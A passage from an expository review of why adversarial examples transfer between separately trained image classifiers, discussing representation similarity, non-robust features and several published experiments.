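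An evasion attacker can't change internal representations, but the construction shows why comparing them may not help her. A rotation leaves every entry in CKA's tables unchanged, so the rotated networks have a CKA of 1, yet they don't share internal attacks. If Q stretches some directions instead, CKA may fall below 1 even though all input attacks still transfer. Two networks can also have identical representations but compute different functions because their output weights differ. Evasion depends on how the functions behave near the altered input, which CKA does not measure.

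Gupta and colleagues tested the distinction on ten ResNet-18s that differed only in their random seeds and classified CIFAR-10 with about 95% accuracy. They took 20 images of one class and looked for a single perturbation that would move them all to another class. They applied it to either the pixels or the activations of one layer, and optimized it on one to seven source networks. Pixel perturbations worked about as well on unseen networks as on the sources, or slightly less well. Perturbations of internal layers did much worse on unseen networks, though the drop was smallest for the first layer.

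This agrees with the construction, but random rotations are only a model of how trained networks differ. The ℓ∞ limits of 0.25 to 1.0 were also very large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 1.0 would let an attacker replace an image with a picture of the other class. Some of the pixel attacks may have transferred because the true label had changed. The experiment didn't measure how often the ten networks disagreed. Their accuracy implies only that any two of them disagreed on at most about 10% of unaltered test images.

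### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave an influential explanation of why separately trained networks respond similarly to altered inputs in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They proposed that images contain *non-robust features*, patterns that help predict the label in ordinary data but that an attacker can reverse with a small change. If networks trained on similar data learn the same patterns, one perturbation can mislead them all.

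"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which each CIFAR-10 training image was altered slightly until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabeled as that class. Most of the new labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on this data set classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, every image of one class received the label of the next class, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and the new network still classified 43.7% of test images correctly.

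The earlier example with two Gaussian classes shows how this can happen. The class means are μ and −μ, where μ has one coordinate of 2 and a hundred of 0.3. An attacker with r = 0.6 moves the average positive to 1.4 in the large coordinate and −0.3 in the others, and relabels it negative. She shifts negatives the opposite way and relabels them positive. The best linear classifier on these data has a weight of −1.4 on the large coordinate, which is the wrong sign, and 0.3 on each small one. Unaltered positives score −1.4 × 2 + 100 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 6.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.3. The small coordinates outweigh the large one, so the classifier labels about 97% of unaltered examples correctly.

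Ilyas and colleagues also linked transfer to the features that networks share. They used a ResNet-50 to build a relabeled data set and trained five architectures on it. The architectures that were more accurate on ordinary test images were also more vulnerable to attacks transferred from a ResNet-50. This accuracy is a proxy for how far the networks use the same features, and a correlation over five architectures can't rule out other causes.

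Nakkiran, in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), constructed perturbations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. A new network trained on the relabeled images learned nothing useful about the original task. Adversarial examples can therefore exist without non-robust features, though these features may explain many of the examples that transfer.

Networks that use the same features can still make different mistakes. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, found that even similar networks often assign different wrong labels to the same altered image. They argue that the networks use the same non-robust features in different ways. The ResNets and transformers in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* also often assigned different wrong labels to the same altered image, although that experiment did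 not test for non-robust features.

Shared features may also come from pretraining. In the deepfake study, shared pretraining raised CW-EOT's success rate by 21 percentage points, and the study cites earlier evidence that fine-tuned networks inherit non-robust features from the pretrained network. A relabeling experiment could test this explanation. If it is right, a detector should learn more from fakes altered on a source that shares the detector's pretraining than from fakes altered on a source that doesn't.
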